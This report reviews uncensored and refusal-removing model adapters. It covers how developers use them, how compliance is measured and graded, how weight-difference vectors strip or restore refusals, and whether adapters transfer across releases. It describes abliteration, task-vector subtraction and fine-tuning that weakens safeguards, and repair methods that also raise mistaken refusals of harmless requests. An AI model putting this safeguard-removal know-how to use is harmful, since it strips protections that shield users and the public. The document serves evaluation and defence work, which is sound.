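The best evidence of what people build with comes from GitHub, where 10a Labs narrowed 44,705 possible projects to its 1,643 applications. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their introductory notes, and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Ollama lets developers add a model from its catalogue to an application with one command. Dolphin is in that catalogue, and 499 of the applications use it. Only 109 use models from the producer whose 192 originals attracted so many copies, though these include some of the most popular applications.

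The timing also suggests that convenience matters. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic increased the production of uncensored models, so a larger supply of models can't have started it. The firm links the rise to improvements in Ollama. That may be right, but interest in running AI at home could have grown for other reasons.

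A manual review for Lin and colleagues gives another reason to doubt 10a Labs' finding that 25% of applications were explicitly malicious. Two security professionals put only 14 of 229 similar projects (6%) in that group, even though they counted erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious. The two studies define "malicious" differently, and the gap between their results shows how much the figure depends on the definition.

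An adapter is less convenient than a complete model because the user has to match it with the right base. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 public adapters for each of two families of base models and checked whether each adapter suited the particular base chosen for the test. Only 6 of the 80 passed. Among the adapters that loaded at all, 66% belonged to a different base model and another 18% contained changes close to zero. Many of the rejected adapters would work well with their own base, and the sample wasn't limited to adapters that remove refusals. Still, someone who picks an adapter by the name of a model family may well end up with one that doesn't work, a problem that a quantized full checkpoint avoids.

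People also seem willing to accept large files. The most common repository size in Sokhansanj's data is 15.8 GB, many times the size of an ordinary adapter. This evidence doesn't directly measure demand for adapters, and that demand could change quickly if a popular program made them as easy to load as complete models. For now, small size alone probably won't bring an adapter many users. A reviewer can learn more about its likely reach by checking whether anyone has merged it into a model and quantized it, and whether a program like Ollama offers that version.

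## Measuring what an adapter removes

Uploaders decide whether to call a model "uncensored", and models with that label differ widely in how they behave. When Sokhansanj gave 20 of them the same unsafe requests, one answered 96% of the requests and another answered 35%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the altered model complies, whether its answers are correct and useful, and how much of its ordinary ability it has lost. Compliance is the easiest of these to measure, and published tests often measure only compliance.

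### Twenty altered models and five originals

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, favouring large and recent ones from a range of families, and compared them with five unaltered models. He used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to draft the unsafe requests, then edited them by hand. He avoided the standard public test sets because people who make uncensored models may have trained their models on them. All but three of the requests were free of jailbreaking tricks.

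Another AI model then graded the responses, distinguishing flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, safer alternatives to the request, partial answers and full answers. The compliance rates given earlier, averaging 80.0% for the altered models and 19.2% for the unaltered ones, count partial and full answers as compliance, and nonsense and technical errors as non-compliance. One unaltered model, a small DeepSeek variant of Qwen, complied with 39% of requests, and the other four averaged about 14%. Larger altered models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones.

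The article says there were 50 requests, but its appendix lists 49. The scores also fit 49 better, since 50 requests would make every percentage even, and many of the published ones are odd. The mix of requests matters more than the missing one. Of the 49, 23 concern Chinese rules. One of these asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and it counts as much toward the average as a request for instructions for making an illegal drug.

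The two groups also differ in file format. Twelve of the altered models were GGUF files, which are usually quantized, while none of the unaltered ones were. Most of the altered models had no unaltered counterpart in the test. The smallest altered model had 14 billion parameters, although 8 billion is the most common size among uncensored models. None of the altered models was identified as an adapter. The 80.0% is therefore a reasonable estimate for large uncensored checkpoints, but it doesn't show what a particular adapter will do.

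Three pairs allow a fairer comparison because the test included both the original model and an altered version that was not a GGUF file. These scores come from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which also reports full answers separately.

| Base model | Any answer, original | Any answer, altered | Full answer, original | Full answer, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 4% | 67% | 2% | 57% |
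| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 12% | 82% | 10% | 69% |
| DeepSeek variant of Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 41% | 59% | 35% | 53% |

The altered versions of the two 14-billion-parameter models have similar compliance rates, 67% and 59%. But alteration added 63 percentage points to the first model's rate and only 18 to the second's, because the second, a DeepSeek variant, already answered many unsafe requests. Before alteration, it answered more of them than the least compliant "uncensored" model in the test. A compliance rate published without the base model's rate is therefore little evidence of what the alteration did.

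Small differences between models also mean little. With 49 requests, a single answer moves a score by two points, and a score of 80% could be off by about 11 points either way by chance. That margin is far too small to explain a rise of 63 points, but it could easily change the order of two models five points apart.

### How the grader changes the score

The preprint reported averages of 74.1% for the altered models and 18.8% for the unaltered ones. The main documented change in the published article is the grader. Sokhansanj first used a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek variant of Llama, then switched to GPT-5 after comparing five models' labels with his own for 300 responses.

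| Grading model | Agreed on whether the model complied | Agreed on the exact category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek variant of Llama 70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

The change of grader probably explains most of the difference. As a made-up example, suppose a grader misses 8% of compliant answers and wrongly counts 2% of refusals as compliance. A model that complies 80% of the time would score 74%, because the grader has many compliant answers to miss. A model that complies 19% of the time would still score about 19%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The actual scores moved in much the same way.

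The new grades also changed a finding about damage to the models. The preprint reported a notable increase in errors among altered models and attributed it to instability caused by removing refusals. In the published article, only 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. Poor grading can therefore exaggerate the damage to an altered model as well as its safety.

The figure had already changed from 74.1% to 80.0% in the October 2025 article, so the journal's January 2026 notice cannot explain the change. The notice may have revised the 80.0% or other figures, but Drexel University's catalogue entry for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* doesn't describe the notice's contents.

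GPT-5's near-perfect agreement also deserves some caution, because Sokhansanj labelled the 300 responses alone. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled the same 200 responses as refusals or non-refusals and agreed on 195 (97.5%). GPT-5 matched Sokhansanj more closely than that on a harder task with more categories. The responses he labelled may have been unusually clear, but a second person's labels would have been a useful check.

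A grader that did well in one study may not do well in another. gpt-oss-120b did well for Sokhansanj, but when Agnihotri and colleagues tried a gpt-oss model as a grader, its grades correlated negatively with the human labels. Their check used only ten prompts, so it may exaggerate the problem. They also tried searching responses for typical refusal phrases, but this overcounted refusals because many helpful answers contain a standard warning. Asking a model to grade its own responses was worse. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classed nearly all their own responses to harmful requests as refusals, including some that were not.

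*Guardrails Under Test* reports that in the pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, 15% of nearly 2,500 responses warned about the danger of the request but still supplied the content. A grader that checks only the opening sentence would count these as refusals.

### Compliance is not capability

A model that no longer refuses a question can still answer it incorrectly. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so if the developer kept a hazardous subject out of the training data, the model will mostly give vague or invented answers about it.

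*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, separately scores a model's accuracy, its compliance with harmful requests and the general quality of its text, before and after someone removes its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 models, larger models showed more dangerous capability once their safeguards were gone. Sokhansanj found no such pattern for compliance. Two adapters can therefore produce the same compliance rate while one exposes far more useful knowledge than the other, because its base model is more capable.

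How much correctness matters also depends on the request. A wrong chemical procedure fails and may injure the person who tries it, but a fake news story or phishing email only has to be convincing. Many of Sokhansanj's requests ask for this kind of persuasive or deceptive writing, which most large chat models can already produce competently. Compliance is a fairly good guide to usefulness for those requests, but a much worse one for requests that need specialist knowledge.

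Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness directly by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that about a third of the pilot's responses offered real help beyond such a search. Since 57% of responses were full refusals, roughly three-quarters of the rest were useful by the group's own grading. If that grading is right, models that answered these requests usually gave real help. However, nearly all the models in the pilot still had their safeguards, and the requests a model refuses may be the ones it would answer worst.

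The gap can be much larger. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer gives 100 unsafe requests to a base model, first without an adapter and then with it, and asks specialists to check the answers.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Base model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 20 |
| Answered, but too vague to use | 3 | 25 |
| Answered in detail, but wrong | 5 | 28 |
| Answered correctly and usably | 12 | 27 |

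The adapter raises the compliance rate from 20% to 80%, but the share of those answers that are correct and usable falls from 60% to 34%. Correct, usable answers therefore rise by only 15 points, from 12% to about 27% of requests. An uploader could truthfully say that the adapter quadruples compliance, and a critic could truthfully say that most of its answers are useless, but the decision to host the file also depends on what the answers are about. Fifteen more usable answers per hundred requests about petty fraud may be tolerable when other uncensored models already give them, whereas even one about a biological weapon may not be.

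Accuracy may have fallen because the base model knows little about the requests it used to refuse, or because the adapter damaged the model. To find out which, the reviewer can take the 20 requests that the base model already answered and compare its answers with and without the adapter. If the answers are worse with the adapter, it has probably done some damage, but if they are just as good, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer the requests it used to refuse.

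### What ability the model loses

Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that removing refusals can leave a model's abilities nearly intact, though *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the damage can be larger. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* states that altered models "maintain comparable performance on benign tasks", but its test cannot show this because it contained no harmless requests. The low rate of nonsense rules out a general collapse, but a model can write fluently and still have become worse at arithmetic or medical facts. If a reviewer compares a 4-bit altered model with a 16-bit original, some of the lost accuracy may also come from quantization, which rounds the weights.

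### How far earlier safety training survives

Developers usually teach refusals after pretraining, but they can also change the pretraining text itself. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether this makes refusals harder to remove. They used several versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 whose makers had prepared the pretraining text in different ways. One version learned only from text that a classifier had judged safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags marking harmful material, example refusals, or all of these. The researchers suppressed the refusal signal in a copy of each version, then compared the copy with the original on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

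The version trained on everything refused most of the harmful requests both before and after the signal was removed, and its refusals fell less than those of any other version. The version trained on safe text with rewritten passages and tags also lost few refusals. The version trained on rewritten passages without tags or example refusals at first refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it answered many of them after the removal. Filtering alone didn't protect refusals either. The models rarely refused harmless requests before or after the removal, so it had not made them reject everything.

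Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on example refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their results for ordinary chat models, among which Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, are broadly consistent with this. However, none of the SmolLM2 versions had example refusals as its only safety measure, and adding example refusals to the rewritten text made the model more resistant. The study supports combining several measures more strongly than it supports ranking them individually.

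The study also tested only one small model family in this detail, and only one way of removing refusals. Qwen3 lost no refusals in the study, but in Sokhansanj's preprint, two Qwen3 models whose maker had combined abliteration with further training answered 88% and 90% of unsafe requests. A model that resists one technique may therefore still lose its refusals to an adapter made with another. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that an international team tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that people could modify all of them to bypass their safeguards.

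Agnihotri and colleagues counted refusals but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model trained on filtered text may stop refusing but still know little about the subject, so their results could understate how much protection the filtering gives.

### Controls for a fair comparison

To attribute a difference to the adapter, a reviewer has to keep everything else the same. That means checking at least the following:

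- The baseline should be the exact base model the adapter is meant for, without the adapter. Another model from the same family may have a very different refusal rate.
- Both versions need the same requests in the same words. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the compliance of five open-weight models ranged from 14.7% for requests about trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance, and the topic explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, replacing a harmful stated purpose with research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same.
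- Both versions should run at the same precision, with the same software and settings.
- The test should include harmless requests. Questions with known answers can reveal lost ability, while innocent questions that sound alarming can show whether the adapter also fixes mistaken refusals, which is the main legitimate reason to want one.
- The same grader should judge both versions, and a person should check a sample of its decisions from each without knowing which version produced the answer.

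These controls are easier to apply to a separate adapter than to a full checkpoint. The reviewer can load the base model once and run every request with the adapter off and then on, so the precision and software stay the same. With a quantized checkpoint from a redistributor, the reviewer first has to work out which model it came from, then find or make a copy of that model quantized the same way.

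## Weight differences as add-ons: task vectors and chat vectors

Switching an adapter on adds numbers to the base model's weights, and switching it off subtracts them. The same arithmetic works for any change to a model's weights, whether or not it was made with LoRA. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones gives a set of differences that people can store, share and add to other models of the same shape. An adapter is a compact form of such a set. Some sets introduce refusals into a model, and others weaken them.

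### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the difference a task vector:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

new weights = starting weights + λ × task vector

The number λ sets the strength of the change. Here is the arithmetic for an imaginary model with only three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
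| Original model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Task vector | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Original plus half the vector | 2.15 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Original minus the vector | 1.7 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

Adding the whole vector to the original model's weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction. It isn't obvious that arithmetic on weights should have sensible effects on behaviour, since a model whose weights are halfway between those of two others need not behave like a mix of the two.

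Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic public comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered that share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments worked less well, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2. A random vector of the same size had no effect on either measure, so the improvement depended on which weights changed and in which direction.

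An automatic classifier scored 1,000 outputs from each model, so the drop was from about 48 toxic outputs to 8. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the experiment did not test refusals. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B, a larger model. The paper attributes this to overlap between the toxic vector and vectors for unrelated skills, which meant that subtracting enough to reduce toxicity also damaged those skills. The weight difference between a model before and after training includes every change the training made, even unintended ones.

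People can also add several vectors together. When Ilharco and colleagues combined pairs of image-classification vectors in one model, it kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialised models on average, and with all eight vectors it kept 91.2%. They also found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face. For each of four text classifiers, they added the vector from the model that helped most, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. This tiny gain required no access to the data used to train the uploaded models.

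### Chat vectors

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the whole of instruction tuning. A chat vector is the weights of an instruction-tuned model minus the weights of the pretrained model it came from. Developers who adapt Llama 2 to another language often train the pretrained model further on text in that language, then have to teach it to follow instructions and refuse. Huang and colleagues replaced that second step by adding the chat vector from the English model.

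Their main test used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained further on Traditional Chinese text and then fine-tuned on about 80,000 examples of requests and answers. They gave it 200 prompts in each of seven safety categories, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in the four categories where the fine-tuned model did worst. The last column shows results for Llama 2's chat version after the same Chinese training.

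| Category | Fine-tuned, no chat vector | Fine-tuned, chat vector added | Chat version, then Chinese training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Crime | 37.5% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Discrimination | 24.0% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

Safe behaviour learned mostly in English therefore carried over to a model answering Chinese prompts. Adding the vector after the Chinese training also worked better than starting with the chat model, probably because training the chat model on Chinese erased some of what it had learned.

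Halving a vector doesn't reliably halve its effect on refusals. Huang and colleagues also tried half the vector on Chinese-LLaMA, a separate Chinese model. Without instruction tuning of its own, this model gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the insult prompts with the full vector and 47.5% with half. Its instruction-following score fell too, from 7.07 to 4.61 out of 10, so it was a worse chatbot in general. In a version that already had instruction tuning, half the vector was about as safe as the whole.

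The full vector also had the unwanted effect of making the Chinese-LLaMA model without its own instruction tuning answer many safety prompts in English. It answered only 20.9% of them in Chinese. Huang and colleagues also report that the vector preserved the model's knowledge, but their evidence is weak because the models scored about 26% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

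Ordinary instruction-following can carry over just as strongly. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took a full weight difference from the previous Llama release and added it to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4 to 83.3, compared with 80.5 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. This result does not establish how far refusal-removing adapters can transfer between releases.

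### Refusals can travel with other changes

Because models mostly learn to refuse during instruction training, the weight difference between a pretrained model and its chat version includes refusal behavior along with everything else that makes it a chat model. Adding that difference to another model usually transfers the refusals too. A difference that covers only a later change, such as a new writing style, may not include refusal behavior, and adding it can weaken refusals already in the model, deliberately or by accident.

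Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by a large amount. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on five ordinary datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus computer code and mathematics. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of 550 test questions. The average rose to 33.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA and to 22.2% after full fine-tuning. The mathematics and code adapters removed refusals even though they weren't designed to.

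### Adding safety back

People can use the same property to repair a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated a "safety vector" by comparing the safe model with a less safe counterpart and added it to each of their weakened models. They avoided the ordinary chat vector because it mixes safety with general helpfulness.

Across three other sets of harmful questions, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in the models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones. Performance on the tasks the models had just learned dropped by about 2.4% and 0.5% respectively. The repair was incomplete, particularly for the LoRA models, which still gave harmful answers to about 12% of the 550-question set. Some of those 550 questions were also used to produce the vector, but the drop on the other three sets suggests that the vector wasn't just fitted to particular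 questions.

Adding a safety vector can also make a model less safe. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the Bhardwaj method to a model fine-tuned for medical questions, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.3% to 23.3%. They attribute this to safety and ordinary reasoning being hard to separate in the weights. Their own method, which tries to isolate the safety change and limit its interference with the model's specialist skills, reduced the rate to 0.2%. They were promoting a competing method, but their result is a good reason to test a repaired model before relying on it.

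In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) put the repair into a small adapter. They use the official chat model once to estimate an internal signal linked to safe behaviour, then store a change that strengthens this signal as a rank-1 adapter. The adapter needs only 8,192 numbers for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. A host can attach the same file to any fine-tuned version of that chat model and remove it later, without retraining.

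They tested the patch on public models from Hugging Face and on the official pretrained version of the smallest Llama. The 15 test sets covered harmful requests, help with hacking, mistaken refusals and general ability. Each cell in the table below gives the average score before and after patching, and higher is always better.

| Base model | Versions patched | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting hacking requests | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
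|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The patch made every group safer on average, but every group also refused more harmless requests. It was a poor fit for the small Qwen models, because fine-tuning had barely changed their resistance to harmful requests but had cut their score for accepting harmless ones from 46.4 to 26.3. The patch lowered that score slightly further. Three of the eight small Llama models also had a lower overall score after the patch.

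These gains are uncertain, and Han and Takahashi treat their size as only a rough guide. Three AI judges labelled each response, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For some groups of models, relying on one judge instead of the majority turned a safety gain into a loss. The tests also barely distinguished an abliterated Llama 3.2 from the official version. The abliterated model scored only 1.9 points lower on resisting harmful requests and, oddly, 2 points lower on accepting harmless ones. Abliteration had a far larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B in Tech Against Terrorism's test, so Han and Takahashi's tests may be poor at detecting changes in refusals, at least in very small models.

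Han and Takahashi also warn that people could misuse the same method to weaken refusals, and they plan a staged release of the adapters with a review for misuse. A hub that banned every adapter affecting refusals would therefore block repairs too, and a hub that accepted anything labelled "safety" would have to rely on uploaders to label their adapters accurately. Like any adapter, the patch protects only while it is attached. It can help a company that serves a public model to customers, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it off.

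### Full differences and small ones

A full weight difference has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the altered checkpoint. This is one reason to share a low-rank approximation instead.

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and a low-rank approximation keeps only the largest few. If the pieces of a weight difference have sizes 10, 4, 1 and 0.5, the two largest account for 98.9% of the change by the usual measure, the sum of squares. The discarded 1.1% could still matter, because a small change in the weights can noticeably affect behaviour. *LSSF* (2026), a method for restoring safety, therefore chooses its approximation by how little it changes each layer's output rather than by how closely it matches the weights.

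How much an approximation loses depends partly on the method used to change the weights. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examined models aligned with LoRA and found that the number of non-negligible components in the weight change exactly equalled the adapter's rank. A small file can therefore hold such a change in full, even after the adapter is merged into a checkpoint. Suppressing a single internal direction is also a low-rank change, so most abliterated models probably compress well. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) observed that full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many more directions, some of which an approximation has to discard.

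The discarded part may have little to do with refusals. *LoRA is All You Need* argues that a small low-rank change may be enough to make a model behave safely, because earlier studies linked safety to only a few directions. *LoX* (2025) proposes that safety depends on the largest components of the alignment change, and that later fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting them. If so, a low-rank approximation could keep most of a change in refusals while losing much of the rest of the weight difference. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety occupies a separate part of the weights.

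Han and Takahashi's results offer some support for small files. On the eight small Llama versions, their rank-1 patch and the full-size vector of Bhardwaj and colleagues each raised the overall score by 2.3 points. The patch improved safety more, while the full-size vector slightly reduced mistaken refusals. But the two changes were derived differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the full-size vector's effect would survive compression. An uploader who extracts an adapter from an uncensored checkpoint may quote that checkpoint's compliance rate. The adapter needs its own test, because it could remove fewer refusals or do more damage than the checkpoint.

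## Will an adapter work on a newer release or a derivative?

A successful test of a refusal-removing adapter shows that it works on one base model. But developers keep updating their models, and other people make their own versions, so a reviewer also has to ask which other models the same adapter would affect. Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. For a popular new release, the answer may matter little, since full uncensored versions usually appear within days. It matters more for the many lesser-known derivatives for which nobody has made an uncensored version.

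### Four kinds of related model

The other model may be a fine-tune of the same base, such as a chat model that a hospital has trained further on medical questions. It may be a point release, which the developer made by training the existing model further. It may have the same design but have been trained anew from random weights, or it may have a new architecture, with different layers or a different vocabulary.

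| Other model | Do the adapter's matrices fit? | Effect of copying an update, in tests on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of the same base | Yes | Keeps some of its benefit |
| Point release | Yes | Keeps anything from about half to nearly all of its benefit |
| Same design, retrained from scratch | Yes | Mostly no benefit, sometimes severe damage |
| New architecture | Partly or not at all | Almost none |

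Version numbers are a poor guide to which of these applies. Microsoft kept the same width and number of layers from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, while Alibaba changed the layers from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, even though the Phi step sounds larger.

Much of an adapter made for Qwen3-1.7B has no matching matrices in the model's successor, Qwen3.5-2B, and the parts that still fit would modify a different network. The adapter attaches to matrices in all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, and 18 of them use a different attention mechanism that lacks some of those matrices. The vocabulary, the numbered list of text fragments a model can read and write, also grew from 151,936 entries to 248,320, and the numbering changed.

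An adapter that only partly fits a newer model is not much more useful than one that doesn't fit at all. Chen and colleagues trained adapters that tag films the way a particular user would, then copied the parts that fit from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The copied parts changed the new model's answers for only 107 of 2,555 films and raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. LoRASuite, a published method for converting adapters between models, lowered accuracy from 26.3% with no adapter to 8.9%, not far above the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 tags. LoRASuite's released code doesn't support this pair of models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the published equations, and a mistake in it could explain part of the result.

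Their own system, Heirloom, trains a new adapter so that the new model imitates the old model's answers, rather than converting the old adapter. Across three upgrades to new architectures, the change in film-tagging accuracy ranged from a 0.3-point drop to a 1.9-point gain. Behaviour can therefore carry over to a new architecture, but only if somebody trains a new adapter for the new model, and a hub would have to judge that adapter separately.

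### Why matching dimensions aren't enough

An adapter will load on any model whose weight matrices have the right dimensions, but it may not do anything useful there, because two models with the same dimensions can use their weights differently to produce the same abilities.

A tiny model might have two internal units, A and B. A multiplies the input by 2, B multiplies it by 5, and the output is 3A + B, so an input of 1 gives 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. Swapping the two units, along with the weights applied to their outputs, gives a second model in which A multiplies by 5, B multiplies by 2, and the output is A + 3B. An input of 1 now gives 5 + 3 × 2, which is still 11, and the two models give the same output for every other input too.

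Suppose fine-tuning the original model raises A's multiplier by 1. The model's output rises to 3 × 3 + 5 = 14. The same change to the swapped model raises A's multiplier from 5 to 6, and the output rises only to 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, because A does a different job in that model. An adapter is a long list of such changes, defined for one set of weights.

Further training usually changes a model's weights gradually, so most units keep the same function and an old adapter still modifies roughly the right ones. When a model is trained from new random weights, nothing makes its units form in the same order.

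Researchers often describe this kind of closeness as linear mode connectivity. To test for it, they blend the weights of two models of the same shape, first 90% of one and 10% of the other, then 80% and 20%, and so on. The models are linearly connected if every blend works about as well as the two originals. If the blends in the middle work badly, the two models have probably arranged their abilities differently, so averaging their weights disrupts those abilities.

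In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to an update when the new model comes from a separate training run. They used two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which had the same design but different training data. They fine-tuned the older version to classify four kinds of image and added each resulting change in weights, called a task vector, to the newer one. They also tried "re-basing" the task vector, or reordering it to match how the new model arranges its units. The figures below are percentages of images classified correctly, calculated from the gains and losses they report.

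| Images | New model alone | Old update added unchanged | Old update re-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Without re-basing, the update helped on none of the four tasks and nearly halved accuracy on house numbers. In two cases it also cut accuracy on an unrelated set of images by about 16 points. Re-basing prevented nearly all of this damage but recovered little of the original skill. The fine-tuned older model scored 75% on textures and well above 95% on the other tasks, so a gain of 5 points on satellite photographs is a small part of what fine-tuning had achieved.

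Re-basing did somewhat better on four language tasks, with gains of 2.5 to 6.5 points. But that test used CLIP's small text component, which classifies sentences and doesn't generate text, so the study doesn't show whether re-basing would work on a chat model.

### Updates often survive continued training

Updates can carry over well between closely related models. In the Llama transfer experiment described earlier, Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.0 instruction update to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training. The resulting model followed instructions better than Meta's chat version, but its scores on other tests were mixed.

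| Test | Llama 3.1 pretrained | With the 3.0 update | Official Llama 3.1 chat model | Official Llama 3.0 chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

The transferred update recovered most of the gain in school mathematics. In competition mathematics and general knowledge, the resulting model scored much closer to the old chat model than to the new one. Most of Meta's improvement in competition mathematics seems to have come from its newer instruction training, which the old update doesn't contain. The reverse transfer supports this. When Lin and colleagues added the 3.1 update to the pretrained Llama 3.0, its competition mathematics score rose from 17.3 to 44.7,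 far above the official 3.0 chat model's 28.8.

The target in these experiments was a pretrained model with no instruction training, whereas someone who wants to remove refusals starts with a chat model that has already had instruction training. Lin and colleagues came closer to that situation when they fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model in three languages, added each update to the Llama 3.1 chat model, and measured general knowledge in each language.

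| Language | Llama 3.0 chat | Llama 3.0 chat, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 chat | Llama 3.1 chat with the 3.0 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The Turkish update worked as well on the new release as on the old one. The Sinhala update brought no improvement, because the new release was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned old one. So an update can stop being useful even when it transfers without doing much damage. The test has four options per question, so scores near 25 are no better than guessing. The Malagasy results in particular cover a narrow range.

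To find out how close two models need to be for an update to transfer, Lin and colleagues used five published pretraining snapshots of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Snapshots 1, 2 and 3 come from the long main phase of pretraining and are about 300,000 training steps apart. Snapshots 4 and 5 come from a short final phase on higher-quality and more scientific text and are only 6,000 steps apart. The researchers fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics examples, then added each update to the other four snapshots. The table shows the resulting GSM8K scores.

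| Update added | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From snapshot 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From snapshot 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From snapshot 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From snapshot 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From snapshot 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
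| Its own | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Snapshot 4 scored 64.5 before fine-tuning and 75.7 with its own fine-tuning update. The update from its neighbour, snapshot 5, raised its score to 72.9, three-quarters of that gain. The update from snapshot 1 cut its score to 27.5. All the snapshots come from the same model and all the updates from the same examples, so the damage must come from how far the weights had moved between snapshots 1 and 4.

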